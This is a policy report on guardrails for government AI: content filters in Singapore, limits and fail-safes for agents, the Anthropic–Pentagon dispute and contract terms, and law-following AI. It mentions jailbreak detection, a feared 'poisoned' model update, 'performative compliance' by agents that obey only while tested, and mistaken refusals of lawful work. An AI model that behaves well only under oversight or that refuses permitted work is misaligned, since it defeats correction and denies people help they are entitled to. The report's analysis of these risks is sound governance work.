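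In January 2026, almost two years after the reporters published the chatbot's errors, New York's new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, planned to shut it down. The stated reason was largely money, as he was looking for savings to close a $12 billion budget gap. Mamdani called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reported that the city had not yet set a date for taking it down, but VICE describes it as discontinued.

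The chatbot was part of a larger programme, also called MyCity, on which the city had spent $100 million. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* concluded that the city had managed both the project and its contracts poorly.

### Singapore's shared filters

Singapore builds filters centrally, so that each agency doesn't have to write its own. GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency, runs a service called Sentinel. An agency's software sends it questions and draft answers to check, and the agency can adjust how confident a filter must be before it raises an alarm. Sentinel's filters include:

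- LionGuard, which looks for offensive or unsafe language in questions and answers;
- PromptGuard, which looks for jailbreaks and for hidden instructions to the model;
- Off-Topic, which looks for questions outside the service's purpose;
- Cloak, a detector of personal data, which GovTech was still connecting directly to Sentinel.

Most off-topic questions are harmless, but a benefits assistant that answers a medical question is giving medical advice that nobody has authorised or tested. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (2024) gives this risk as a reason for building an off-topic filter.

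GovTech also offers agencies approved commercial models with Sentinel already built in, according to GovInsider's *Five ways that GovTech Singapore is derisking AI development*. A small agency gets the filters by default, but any weakness in them affects every service that uses them. GovTech warns that jailbreak filters are trained on known attacks and may miss new ones. It advises agencies to use structured inputs instead of free text where they can, because a form that accepts only a date leaves little room for an attack.

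Singapore needed its own language filter because many residents speak Singlish, which mixes English with Chinese, Malay and Tamil. *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes the current version. An OpenAI model converts each text into 3,072 numbers that represent its meaning, and a small program turns those numbers into scores for six kinds of harm, plus an overall score for whether the text is safe. The small program takes up 3.2 megabytes, and GovTech can retrain it in under two minutes, so an agency can update it at almost no cost when slang changes.

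Most of the 26,207 training texts were comments from Singaporean online forums. The filter scored 80.3 on average when the developers trained it on the local comments alone, and 45.3 when they used only public English datasets. The score fell when they added Tamil and Malay translations made by a language model, perhaps because the translations did not preserve the insults.

The table gives the F1 scores that Tan and colleagues report on RabakBench, a Singaporean test set that *Lost in Localization* (2025) introduced. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged texts that are harmful, and recall, the share of harmful texts that the filter flags. It is calculated as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so a filter can't score well by flagging everything or almost nothing. Scores here are on a scale from 0 to 100.

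| Filter | F1, Singlish | F1, Tamil |
|---|---|---|
| LionGuard 2 | 88.1 | 66.6 |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 69.6 | not supported |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 66.0 | 48.7 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 64.0 | 7.4 |
| Google Cloud Model Armor | 62.5 | 73.4 |
| LlamaGuard 4 (12B) | 60.6 | 73.0 |

LionGuard 2 also led in Chinese and Malay. In Tamil, two rivals beat it, so an agency with many Tamil-speaking users should consider adding one of them. OpenAI's filter does reasonably well in Singlish but is close to useless in Tamil, which an agency would miss if it tested the filter only in English.

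The developers of LionGuard 2 also worked on RabakBench, so independent results would be more convincing. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a rival test set, criticizes RabakBench for drawing on forum posts, in which people address each other rather than a chatbot. Tan and colleagues partly addressed this problem by rewriting about 2,100 forum comments as chatbot questions for training. LionGuard 2 relies on OpenAI's model to convert text into numbers, so GovTech may have to retrain and retest the filter whenever OpenAI changes that model.

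### What a second filter adds

How many of an agency's users a filter will block depends on the base rate, the share of requests that are harmful, so the agency can't predict it from an F1 score. Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests, of which 500 are harmful. Filter A catches 90% of the harmful requests and filter B catches 80%. Each wrongly blocks 1% of the 99,500 legitimate requests.

Filter A alone misses 50 harmful requests. If filter B's errors are independent of A's, B catches 80% of them and 10 get through. Filter A also blocks 995 legitimate requests, and B blocks 1% of the remaining 98,505, or about 985 more.

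| Set-up | Harmful requests that get through | Legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 500 | 0 |
| A alone | 50 | 995 |
| A and B, independent errors | 10 | about 1,980 |
| A and B, where B catches only half of what A misses | 25 | about 1,980 |

If the two filters' errors are independent, the second filter stops 40 more harmful requests and blocks 985 more legitimate ones, or about 25 for each harmful request it stops. If it catches only half of what the first filter misses, that ratio rises to about 39. In both cases, roughly four out of five blocked requests are legitimate, even though each filter correctly allows 99% of legitimate requests. Whether the second filter is worth adding depends on the harm it prevents. It probably is if each of the 40 requests would expose someone's tax records, but probably not if they would produce swear words.

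It isn't safe to assume that filters fail independently, because requests that confuse one filter often confuse another. A threat in Tamil that gets past one filter weak in Tamil may well get past a second. GOV.UK Chat uses language models to route questions, write answers and check them, so the checking model may miss some of the errors the writing model makes. The figure of 10 is therefore better treated as an optimistic estimate than as a forecast.

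Overlap in wrongful blocks has the opposite effect. If B blocked the same legitimate requests as A, the total would stay at 995. An agency can measure both kinds of overlap by running the two filters on the same labelled requests, provided the set contains enough harmful ones. It should choose B for how well it catches the harmful requests A misses, even if another filter scores higher on its own.

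### Lawful questions that filters block

The 1,980 blocked requests come from people who did nothing wrong. One might be from a woman who tells a housing chatbot that her partner beats her and asks how to get emergency accommodation. A filter for violent language could block her message, and she would not get information she is entitled to and badly needs.

An information service that declines to answer usually limits a user's freedom of speech only slightly, because it doesn't stop anyone from speaking elsewhere. A filter on a complaints form or public consultation raises a more serious concern, because an agency that discards messages for offensive language will discard some angry but lawful criticism of the government.

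The easiest remedy is to include another source of help with every refusal, such as a phone number or the relevant official page. This helps less for people who used the chatbot because they couldn't navigate the website.

Agencies can also block only the worst content. LionGuard 2 scores content by severity, with hate speech scoring higher than a merely discriminatory remark. An agency could block hate speech but allow discriminatory remarks, though staff and other users would then see more unpleasant messages.

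Deciding how much to explain in a refusal is harder. If the message names the broken rule, an honest user can rephrase the question, but an attacker learns what to change. The British team considered both specific and general messages in 2024 and began with a general one. For personal data, a specific message seems clearly better, since "remove your phone number" helps the user and tells an attacker little.

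A person could also review what the filters block. In the worked example, that would mean reviewing 2,470 requests, which would take about 82 hours at two minutes each. At the same rates, GOV.UK Chat's first 15,000 questions would have needed about 12 hours of review over seven weeks. A small service could manage that much review, but it would come too late for someone who needs a bed that night unless staff were on duty when the question arrived. Reviewers also need a record of what people asked.

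### Logs that record what citizens ask

Staff need logs to find wrong answers and wrongful blocks, but the state can also use those logs to see what people worry about. For example, people may ask what happens if they overstay a visa or earned money while claiming a benefit.

Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat*, the privacy notice for the 2025 app trial, says that a code from the user's government sign-in links their conversations. Users can clear the history from their phones, but the servers keep it for 12 months. The government may share data where the law requires it, for example under a court order or to prevent fraud or other crime. Someone who has made an honest mistake on a benefit claim therefore has a reason not to ask how to correct it. Freelance Informer's *Self-employed* warned readers after the launch that the service links their questions to their identity.

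Asking people to leave out personal details is only a partial solution. Staff had to edit personal information out of a reader's comment on the team's blog post about the pilots.

Logs can protect citizens too. A taxpayer who faces a penalty after following a wrong answer may need to prove what the answer was. LITRG sensibly advises users to take screenshots, but people who trust an answer rarely think to save it.

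An agency can reduce the privacy risk in several ways:

- It can delete logs sooner. A separate UK government assistant for businesses keeps transcripts for 90 days, according to its *Privacy policy AI assistant trial*. But a mistake about an annual tax return may come to light only after that.
- It can cut the link between a conversation and the person's sign-in after a few days. Users then lose their saved history, staff have more trouble tracing a repeat attacker, and the text may still identify someone.
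- It can restrict and record staff access, as GOV.UK Chat does for its administration system. This deters snooping but does not stop a court order.
- It can keep only a random sample of conversations. Staff will then miss rare faults.

For a chatbot that only explains published guidance, removing the link between users and their questions early seems to be the best compromise. The team needs the questions to find faults, but it rarely needs to know who asked them. A service that handles individual claims has less freedom to remove that link, because a claimant may need the full record for an appeal.

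### Limits on agents

The GOV.UK team is already experimenting with agents. Biometric Update's *Chatbots to assume active role in government operations* quotes the team as wanting the chatbot to "evolve from providing answers to performing actions". An agent can act before anyone checks its work, so its guardrails have to govern what it can do.

Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, propose matching an agent's controls to the risks of each of its capabilities, such as running code, browsing the internet or changing files. An agent that processes benefits claims needs to read the income of the claimant whose case is open, but it doesn't need to search everyone's income or change bank details. If the benefits office never grants those permissions, an attacker who tricks the agent can't use them.

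Action limits reduce the harm from errors that narrow permissions still allow. The office could cap the agent at 50 letters an hour and bar it from any change worth more than £100. A faulty rule would then affect dozens of people rather than thousands before someone noticed. The limits cause delays on busy days, when staff have to raise the cap or do the work themselves.

GovTech is building limits of this kind into AI Assistant Desk, a set of tools for Singapore's 150,000 public officers. A registry will track each agent's owner and activities. The limits could stop agents from deleting files or emailing people outside government, and could cap the number of recipients per message, according to The Star's *Singapore to create a registry of AI agents for 150,000 public officers* (2026). Some officers were testing the tools in June 2026, and a wider release was planned for later that year.

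The agent should stop and wait for an official's approval before taking a step that the office can't easily undo, such as ending a benefit or sending a demand for repayment. Approval works only if the official has time to think. An official who must approve 400 actions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, and will soon approve them without checking. The office should therefore let the agent take reversible steps alone, so that the official reviews only the few that are hard to undo.

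Under Singapore's governance framework for agents, launched in January 2026, organisations should "make humans meaningfully accountable" (*Towards Agentic AI Governance*, 2026). Accountability becomes harder when agents from different agencies work together. In May, Singapore extended the framework to systems of several agents and to third-party agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that in these cases the accountable official in one agency can't see the agent that acts for another. If a tax agent sends a wrong income figure to the benefits agent, the benefits official may approve a cut with no sign that the figure is wrong. A shared log of which agent supplied what would help, but it would also create another record about the claimant.

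The last layer is the fail-safe. Engineers have to decide which state is harmless for each kind of action. An agent that sends letters can simply stop sending them. For one that manages benefits, stopping everything could cut off people's income, as happened to the Dutch parents. A safer design freezes the agent's changes, keeps existing payments running and sends open cases to staff. The state will overpay some claimants in the meantime, but that is usually easier to correct than a family's eviction. The fail-safe must also not rely on the agent to stop itself. It can, for example, revoke the agent's passwords and access keys.

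## Deciding who may set, change or remove the guardrails

A fail-safe works only if someone holds the keys it revokes, and every other guardrail also has an owner who can tighten, loosen or switch it off. In GOV.UK Chat, Anthropic trains the model's refusals, the British team writes the system instructions, and data protection law binds both. These three sets of rules rarely conflict over questions about tax, but they can in military work. In February 2026 the US government banned Anthropic's products after the company refused to drop two limits on how the Department of Defense (which now calls itself the Department of War) could use Claude.

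### Limits from the vendor, the agency and the law

Vendors set limits by technical means and by contract, and only the technical ones work without the customer's cooperation. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes three layers of protection in the commercial version of Claude: its training, safeguards that detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and a usage policy that customers accept. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, has weaker monitoring, which records a risk score for each prompt but can't change what the model does. Anthropic can't see the scores. The usage policy is only a contractual promise, and Anthropic can't watch how the military uses the model or stop a use that breaks the policy.

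A vendor is worth listening to because it has usually seen more of its model's failures than any customer has. But limits written for the general public can obstruct official work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission. Vendors also answer to their owners and customers, not to voters, and an agency's limits may change when it changes vendors.

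An agency that sets its own limits knows its work and can change a limit the same day. But an office that wants a particular result can just as quickly relax any limit that prevents it. The Dutch tax administration controlled its own model, forms and procedures, and did not make them less harsh when it could have.

Law binds both the vendor and the agency, and it stays in force when the minister or supplier changes. But legislators are slow, and a contract that allows "all lawful uses" permits anything the law doesn't prohibit. US agencies have, for example, bought phone-location records from data brokers without a warrant. The law might treat AI analysis of such a collection the same as human analysis, even though a few analysts could study only a small part of it, while AI could search all of it and combine it with other records.

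### The Anthropic dispute

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. The company received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's policy for the military already allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

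In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The department asked Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different reason for each limit. On weapons, he argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. Tests could in principle settle whether Claude is reliable enough, though the answer may change with each new model. Whether surveillance law has fallen behind is a question for legislators,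 since no test can show it.

Hegseth objected to any company having a veto. At a meeting on 24 February, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that the department's other vendors would never have such power. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, gave a more practical reason. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders had said in December that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. If that is accurate, the objection is serious, because a commander can't plan an operation that depends on a call the company might not answer.

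Michael also wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter the model during an operation, and that its leadership had questioned a military use that its contract allowed. Before the ban, Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that filed a brief for the government, argues that a vendor can be a risk without intending sabotage, because its ability to withhold, alter or attach conditions to a critical technology may be enough.

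Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise he would declare the company a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. One threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential. Anthropic refused, and the government took several measures:

- On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase it out.
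- About an hour later, Hegseth barred all military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even if it had nothing to do with defence.
- On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.
- On 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Civilian agencies followed quickly. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude, the State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission prohibited the model. These offices lost a tool because of a disagreement about weapons and surveillance, although they do neither kind of work. Meanwhile, Michael was still negotiating, and on 4 March, the day after the designation, he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close".

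### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws that let it exclude suppliers posing a supply chain risk. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
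|---|---|---|
| Supply chain law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Result | For Anthropic, except on one claim and against some agencies | For the Pentagon, by two judges to one |
| Main reasoning | The government punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it a hearing and had no evidence of a sabotage risk | The department had reasonable grounds to fear that Anthropic would manipulate the model's design |
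| Practical effect | Cancels the § 3252 designation and the contractor boycott, and stops agencies from carrying out the president's ban | Lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar it from defence work |

Lin's ruling relies heavily on a change in the government's account. Michael first warned that Anthropic could shut off or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic produced evidence, which the government didn't rebut, that it can't access, change or shut down a model once the military has deployed it. The government then cited a different risk, that Anthropic would supply a "poisoned" update. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it, and that the government hadn't explained in its record why those tests would miss such an update. She also accepted that the Pentagon is free to choose another vendor, so the case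 was about how the government had punished the company.

In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from doing work that the department considered authorised and necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, Katsas had worried that the model was unpredictable, and Judge Neomi Rao had called it "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

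The two opinions agree more about the technology than the results suggest. A vendor that can't reach a deployed model still trains the next one, so it has power through its control over updates. Testing reduces the risk but can't remove it, because a test may miss behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. The same is true of every vendor's model, and in California the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its rivals. The remaining question was whether the department could trust the company. Lin treated the department's distrust as a reaction to public criticism, while the majority in Washington treated it as a judgement about security that courts should rarely second-guess.

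Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the panel for basing key parts of its reading on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe the threats it had in mind. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are too few to support a confident forecast, but they show that the September ruling may not be final.

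The Pentagon turned to other suppliers, and OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of the ban, reportedly with its own "safety layer". In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called that layer "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge of a competitor's contract. Hegseth's January order implies that any vendor signing after it must accept "any lawful use", so a rival's protections have to be built into the product or rest on promises about how the department will interpret the law. Some OpenAI and Google employees, writing in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

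### Presidential memorandum NSPM-11

On 5 June 2026, while both cases were pending, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It replaces a Biden administration memorandum and covers the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other bodies that use national security systems, which the civilian rules in M-25-21 exclude.

The AI that these agencies adopt must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and must operate lawfully. "Steerability" means the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives. "Controllability" means the ability to monitor and correct a system. Neither definition specifies who chooses the objectives or corrects the system, but the rest of the memorandum leaves little doubt that the government does both. Commanders and agency heads remain accountable for the results.

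The central clause on vendors requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" a system that the military depends on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. A vendor that hosts a model on its own servers would probably have to give up the ability to suspend the government's account. Claude Gov, as the California court describes it, already seems to meet the technical part of this requirement, since Anthropic can't access the deployed model.

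The clause is less clear about limits that a vendor builds in before delivery. Suppose a vendor trains a model to refuse to select human targets. The vendor cannot disable the model after delivery, and the government can inspect the refusal and decide not to buy. But an official who needs the model to select a target could say that the vendor has prevented its use. It is also unclear whether a contractual limit counts as preventing a use, because it works only if the government keeps its promise. Agencies would do well to settle this in the contract, before an operation depends on it.

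NSPM-11 also requires agencies to terminate contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The memorandum doesn't define this phrase, but a single refusal during a negotiation wouldn't obviously qualify. The rule also covers subcontractors. An agency head can waive it for up to a year to meet a mission-critical need, but must report the waiver to two White House advisers within 30 days.

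The memorandum bars agencies from developing or using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unauthorised or unlawful surveillance. These prohibitions mostly restate existing law. The memorandum creates no right enforceable in court, so someone who suspects unlawful surveillance would have to rely on the Constitution or a statute. A more detailed policy was due within 90 days, as was a classified annex. The policy should follow the civilian requirements "to the extent appropriate".

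*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the American advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), objects most to the loss of the framework that came with the Biden memorandum. That framework prohibited some uses of AI, identified high-impact ones and set minimum practices for managing their risks. NSPM-11 has no equivalent. EPIC also objects to NSPM-11's references to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", because constitutional protections extend to many noncitizens too. NSPM-11 separately requires respect for the Constitution, which should cover them, but an official who reads only the narrower phrase could miss this.

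Two experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, are less critical of the memorandum in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change, because both administrations made human commanders accountable. Horowitz doubts whether people will trust this White House to apply the policy, and asks how the country benefits from losing a leading AI company's technology. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the first chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, thinks the memorandum settles who controls a deployed system but not who decides what is lawful. Nguyen wants Congress to put the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance, the testing duties and the revised weapons rules into law.

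EPIC's complaint and Horowitz's view are compatible, because a general duty of accountability can survive while the instructions that made it concrete disappear. How much is lost in practice depends on the policies that were to follow. Nguyen's proposal addresses a weakness of both the Biden framework and NSPM-11, which is that the executive writes the rules, interprets them and can withdraw them. A president replaced the Biden framework with a signature, and a later one could replace NSPM-11 the same way.

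### The autonomous-weapons directive

NSPM-11 also told the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, within 90 days. The 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires testing, and senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive does not ban these weapons or require a person to approve each strike.

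The update was due by 3 September 2026, but it isn't clear whether the Pentagon has issued it. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the existing definitions need updating because people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. For example, if a language model ranks 50 possible targets and an officer approves the top ten in a minute, people will disagree about whether the decision was autonomous.

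The directive also affects how much protection "all lawful uses" provides. It is department policy, not a statute, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without Congress. A vendor that drops its own limit on autonomous weapons because the directive already requires human judgement is relying on a text its customer can change. The vendor could ask to have the current wording copied into the contract, so that applying a later revision would at least require a new negotiation.

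### Contract terms for civilian agencies

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies buy through, has written a standard clause for AI. It published drafts in March and June 2026, and the final text has been in force since 19 October. The March draft, which was close to the Pentagon's position, would have let the government use an AI system for any lawful government purpose and barred the system from refusing work because of the vendor's discretionary policies. That wording was only a proposal, so buyers should work from the October text.

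Four parts of any such contract largely determine who controls the guardrails. The first is the list of permitted uses. If it covers every lawful purpose, the vendor's policy no longer rules out uses that the law allows, so the agency has to set its own limits. For instance, a benefits office might promise not to search its chatbot's logs for fraud suspects.

A contract term on refusals must distinguish a vendor's policy from a legal or technical limit. Suppose a model refuses to guess claimants' ethnicity from their surnames. The vendor may have trained it to refuse out of caution, but in many cases the guess would also help an official discriminate unlawfully. An agency that demands the removal of all discretionary refusals could lose a protection it needs. It can avoid this by asking the vendor which kinds of request the model refuses and by testing typical requests from its own work before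 signing.

Agencies need notice of model changes because a vendor can replace a model while keeping the product's name. If an agency tests a chatbot in May and the vendor swaps the model in June, the May results are a poor guide to the answers people now get. Notice after the change is almost no use, because the agency needs enough time to repeat its tests and the right to stay on the old version until it has finished.

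A vendor's ordinary terms may prohibit attempts to get past a model's safeguards, but an agency's testers have to make such attempts, perhaps thousands of them. An automatic abuse monitor could suspend their account before they finish. The contract should give the agency the right to test and name someone at the vendor who can restore access. It should also let the agency share the results with its inspector general and with other agencies, or each new buyer will have to find the same faults.

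Memorandum M-26-04, which OMB issued in December 2025 to carry out a July 2025 executive order, adds terms on "unbiased AI" for the language models that agencies buy. It has two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model should answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete. Under "ideological neutrality", it should be nonpartisan, and its developers should not intentionally build partisan judgements into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

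Agencies must make compliance with both principles a contractual requirement. They must also obtain the vendor's acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or system and its limitations, guidance for users, and a way for users to report outputs that break the principles. An agency that wants more detail can ask about features such as system instructions, content filters and bias tests, but it should avoid demanding the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. If a vendor breaks the terms and fails to correct the problem, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for the cost of removing the system.

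The aim is sound because someone who gets a slanted answer from a tax office can't go to another one. Applying it is harder because the order's own examples of ideological dogma, such as "diversity, equity, and inclusion", come from one side of American politics. Vendors may reasonably wonder whether agencies will look as hard for slant in the other direction. An agency can make the term fairer by agreeing in advance with the vendor on a fixed set of test questions, written in pairs that differ only in political direction. Otherwise, "neutral" could come to mean whatever current officials prefer, and vendors would adjust their models to match.

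An agency that reads the acceptable use policy before signing a contract will find restrictions like Anthropic's two limits while it can still choose another supplier.

### The argument for AI that refuses unlawful orders

All these contracts assume that the agency will obey the law. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) consider what should happen when an official orders an AI agent to break it. They propose that agents in high-stakes settings such as government should serve their principals, the people they act for, only within the law. Their argument can be set out in five steps.

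1. AI agents will become able to do computer-based work as competently as human experts. That includes acts that would be crimes if a person did them, such as falsifying records or hacking a journalist's phone.
2. Governments will give such agents work that officials, police and soldiers do now.
3. The law expects people who act for others to obey the law themselves. A clerk who forges a record on a superior's orders is still responsible for the forgery. Leaders who want to do something illegal therefore need the help of people who have reasons to refuse.
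4. An agent that follows every instruction removes this obstacle, because it has no job or liberty to lose. Punishing the official afterwards may not be enough, since the harm may be irreversible and officials often have legal immunities.
5. Language models can already read laws and reason about them in ordinary language. Developers don't have to translate each statute into computer code, as earlier proposals for law-abiding machines assumed.

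O'Keefe and colleagues conclude from these steps that developers should design agents to refuse illegal actions. They focus on a broad set of legal requirements, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. A shorter article, *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025), adds that governments should verify this behaviour before entrusting agents with public power.

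The third step is weaker than it looks, since human conscience did not stop Dutch officials from investigating every Ghanaian applicant for childcare allowance. This doesn't defeat the argument, because if people often go along with bad orders, a machine that reliably refused them would be more valuable. The fourth step seems the strongest. Ordering hundreds of officials to open thousands of files leaves many potential witnesses, while one official with an obedient AI agent could do the same work overnight.

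### When the law is in dispute

Many government decisions are neither clearly legal nor clearly illegal. Within a month of each other, two federal courts reached opposite conclusions about Anthropic's exclusion, under similar laws and on much the same facts. An agent that has to decide such cases in seconds will sometimes be wrong, since even judges disagree about them after months of argument.

*Bye-bye, Bluebook?* (2025) reports tests of language models on the rules for legal citations, which are long and fussy but much less contested than constitutional law. The models did so poorly that the study concluded law-following AI was not yet technologically ready. Models have improved a great deal since, and formatting a footnote is a poor proxy for recognising a forged record. The result therefore counts for little against refusals in clear cases, but it does count against an agent that tries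 to apply all of administrative law by itself.

The best reply is to limit refusals to clear violations. If an order may be illegal, the agent could pause, explain why and pass the question to the agency's lawyers. Once a court with authority over the agency has ruled, the agent should follow the ruling. This makes the proposal more workable but also more modest. For example, a law-following agent at the Dutch tax office would also have sent out the harsh repayment demands, because the highest administrative court upheld them until 2019.

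### Whether a model should overrule elected officials

Hegseth's complaint about a private veto also applies to refusals. Because the vendor trains the model, its engineers could end up deciding what the law means for an elected government. They could make honest mistakes or pass off company policy as a legal requirement.

In principle, a law-following agent applies rules made by legislatures and courts, not the vendor's preferences. Anthropic's two limits went further than those rules. An agent that followed only the law would carry out any surveillance or military task the law allowed, so the proposal is closer to "all lawful uses" than it first appears. NSPM-11 also requires systems to operate within applicable laws, though it doesn't instruct developers to make them refuse unlawful orders. An agent's refusal, like a clerk's, withdraws its help but leaves the official free to act in person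 and take responsibility.

This reply depends on a sound process for deciding what the agent treats as illegal. If the vendor decides alone, the complaint about a private veto stands. If the agency decides alone, an official who wants to break the law can first change the agent's instructions. Dividing the power would be safer. The agency's lawyers and an outside body, such as an inspector general, could approve a written list of prohibited acts with examples, and the vendor could train the model on it. Neither the vendor nor the agency could change the list without the other's knowledge. Publishing it would let courts and legislators correct it. Some military and intelligence rules would have to stay classified, but a legislative committee could check those.

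Training may also fail to produce the intended behaviour. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) accepts that the law could accommodate agents with legal duties, but warns of "performative compliance", in which an agent obeys the law during tests and breaks it when oversight weakens. If that happened, a government that relied on refusals alone would have little protection outside tests. Narrow permissions and logs are still necessary, because they don't depend on the model's obedience.

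### Refusals in an emergency

A mistaken refusal can lead to deaths if nobody has time to correct it. Suppose malware is spreading through a hospital network, and an official tells an agent to disconnect several private computers that it is spreading from. Interfering with someone else's computer is usually a crime, so a cautious agent might refuse. An emergency power may well permit the order, but the lawyer who could confirm this is asleep.

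Even a very accurate agent would refuse many lawful orders, for the same reason that a good filter blocks many harmless questions. Suppose an agency gives an agent 200,000 instructions a year, of which 20 are clearly unlawful. The agent refuses 19 of the 20, and wrongly refuses one in a thousand of the rest, or about 200. More than nine in ten of its refusals are mistakes. That is tolerable in ordinary work, where an official could review all 219 refusals at about one per working day, but in the hospital a single mistaken refusal could do serious harm.

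Developers can prevent some of these errors by teaching the agent the law's exceptions, which often allow officials to do in an emergency what they could not do otherwise. The agency can rehearse likely emergencies before deployment and look for refusals that would be disastrous. These measures won't cover an emergency that nobody foresaw, so the agency also needs an override.

If the official who gives an unlawful order can override the guardrail alone, it won't stop the order. Requiring approval from a second person outside that official's chain of command, such as a duty lawyer, makes abuse harder and should take only minutes if someone is always on call. The override should expire after a few hours, apply only to the action in question, and send a record to an inspector who can investigate. Where even a few minutes are too long, as in defence against incoming missiles, refusals in the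 middle of an operation are probably the wrong guardrail. Lawyers and commanders should instead decide in advance which actions the system may take, and engineers should make the others impossible.

O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, call law-following AI only "plausibly desirable", which seems suitably cautious. The case for it is strongest in routine civilian work, where an unlawful order could affect thousands of people overnight and an agency can review a refusal the next morning. A benefits office could start by having its AI system refuse a few acts that no lawful instruction would require, such as forging a claimant's signature or deleting evidence before an appeal.

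## Planning the tests before deployment

A pre-deployment test measures how the system behaves before it affects real people. Without one, an agency may not know whether a guardrail works, even after specifying it, building it and agreeing with the vendor on who controls it. The agency turns each guardrail into a measurable claim, sets a pass mark, assembles test questions, chooses a grader, runs the test and reports the uncertainty in the results, in that order.

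Suppose a benefits office wants to launch a chatbot that tells claimants which documents to send and by when. Mistakes about paperwork can cost claimants a lot of money, as when Dutch parents lost a whole year's allowance over one unsigned contract.

### Turning guardrails into measurable claims

The claim "the chatbot gives reliable answers" can't be tested until evaluators define what counts as an unreliable answer. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), written for a group of nine countries and the EU, tells evaluators to define precisely what they are measuring, state what they leave out, and measure each part separately.

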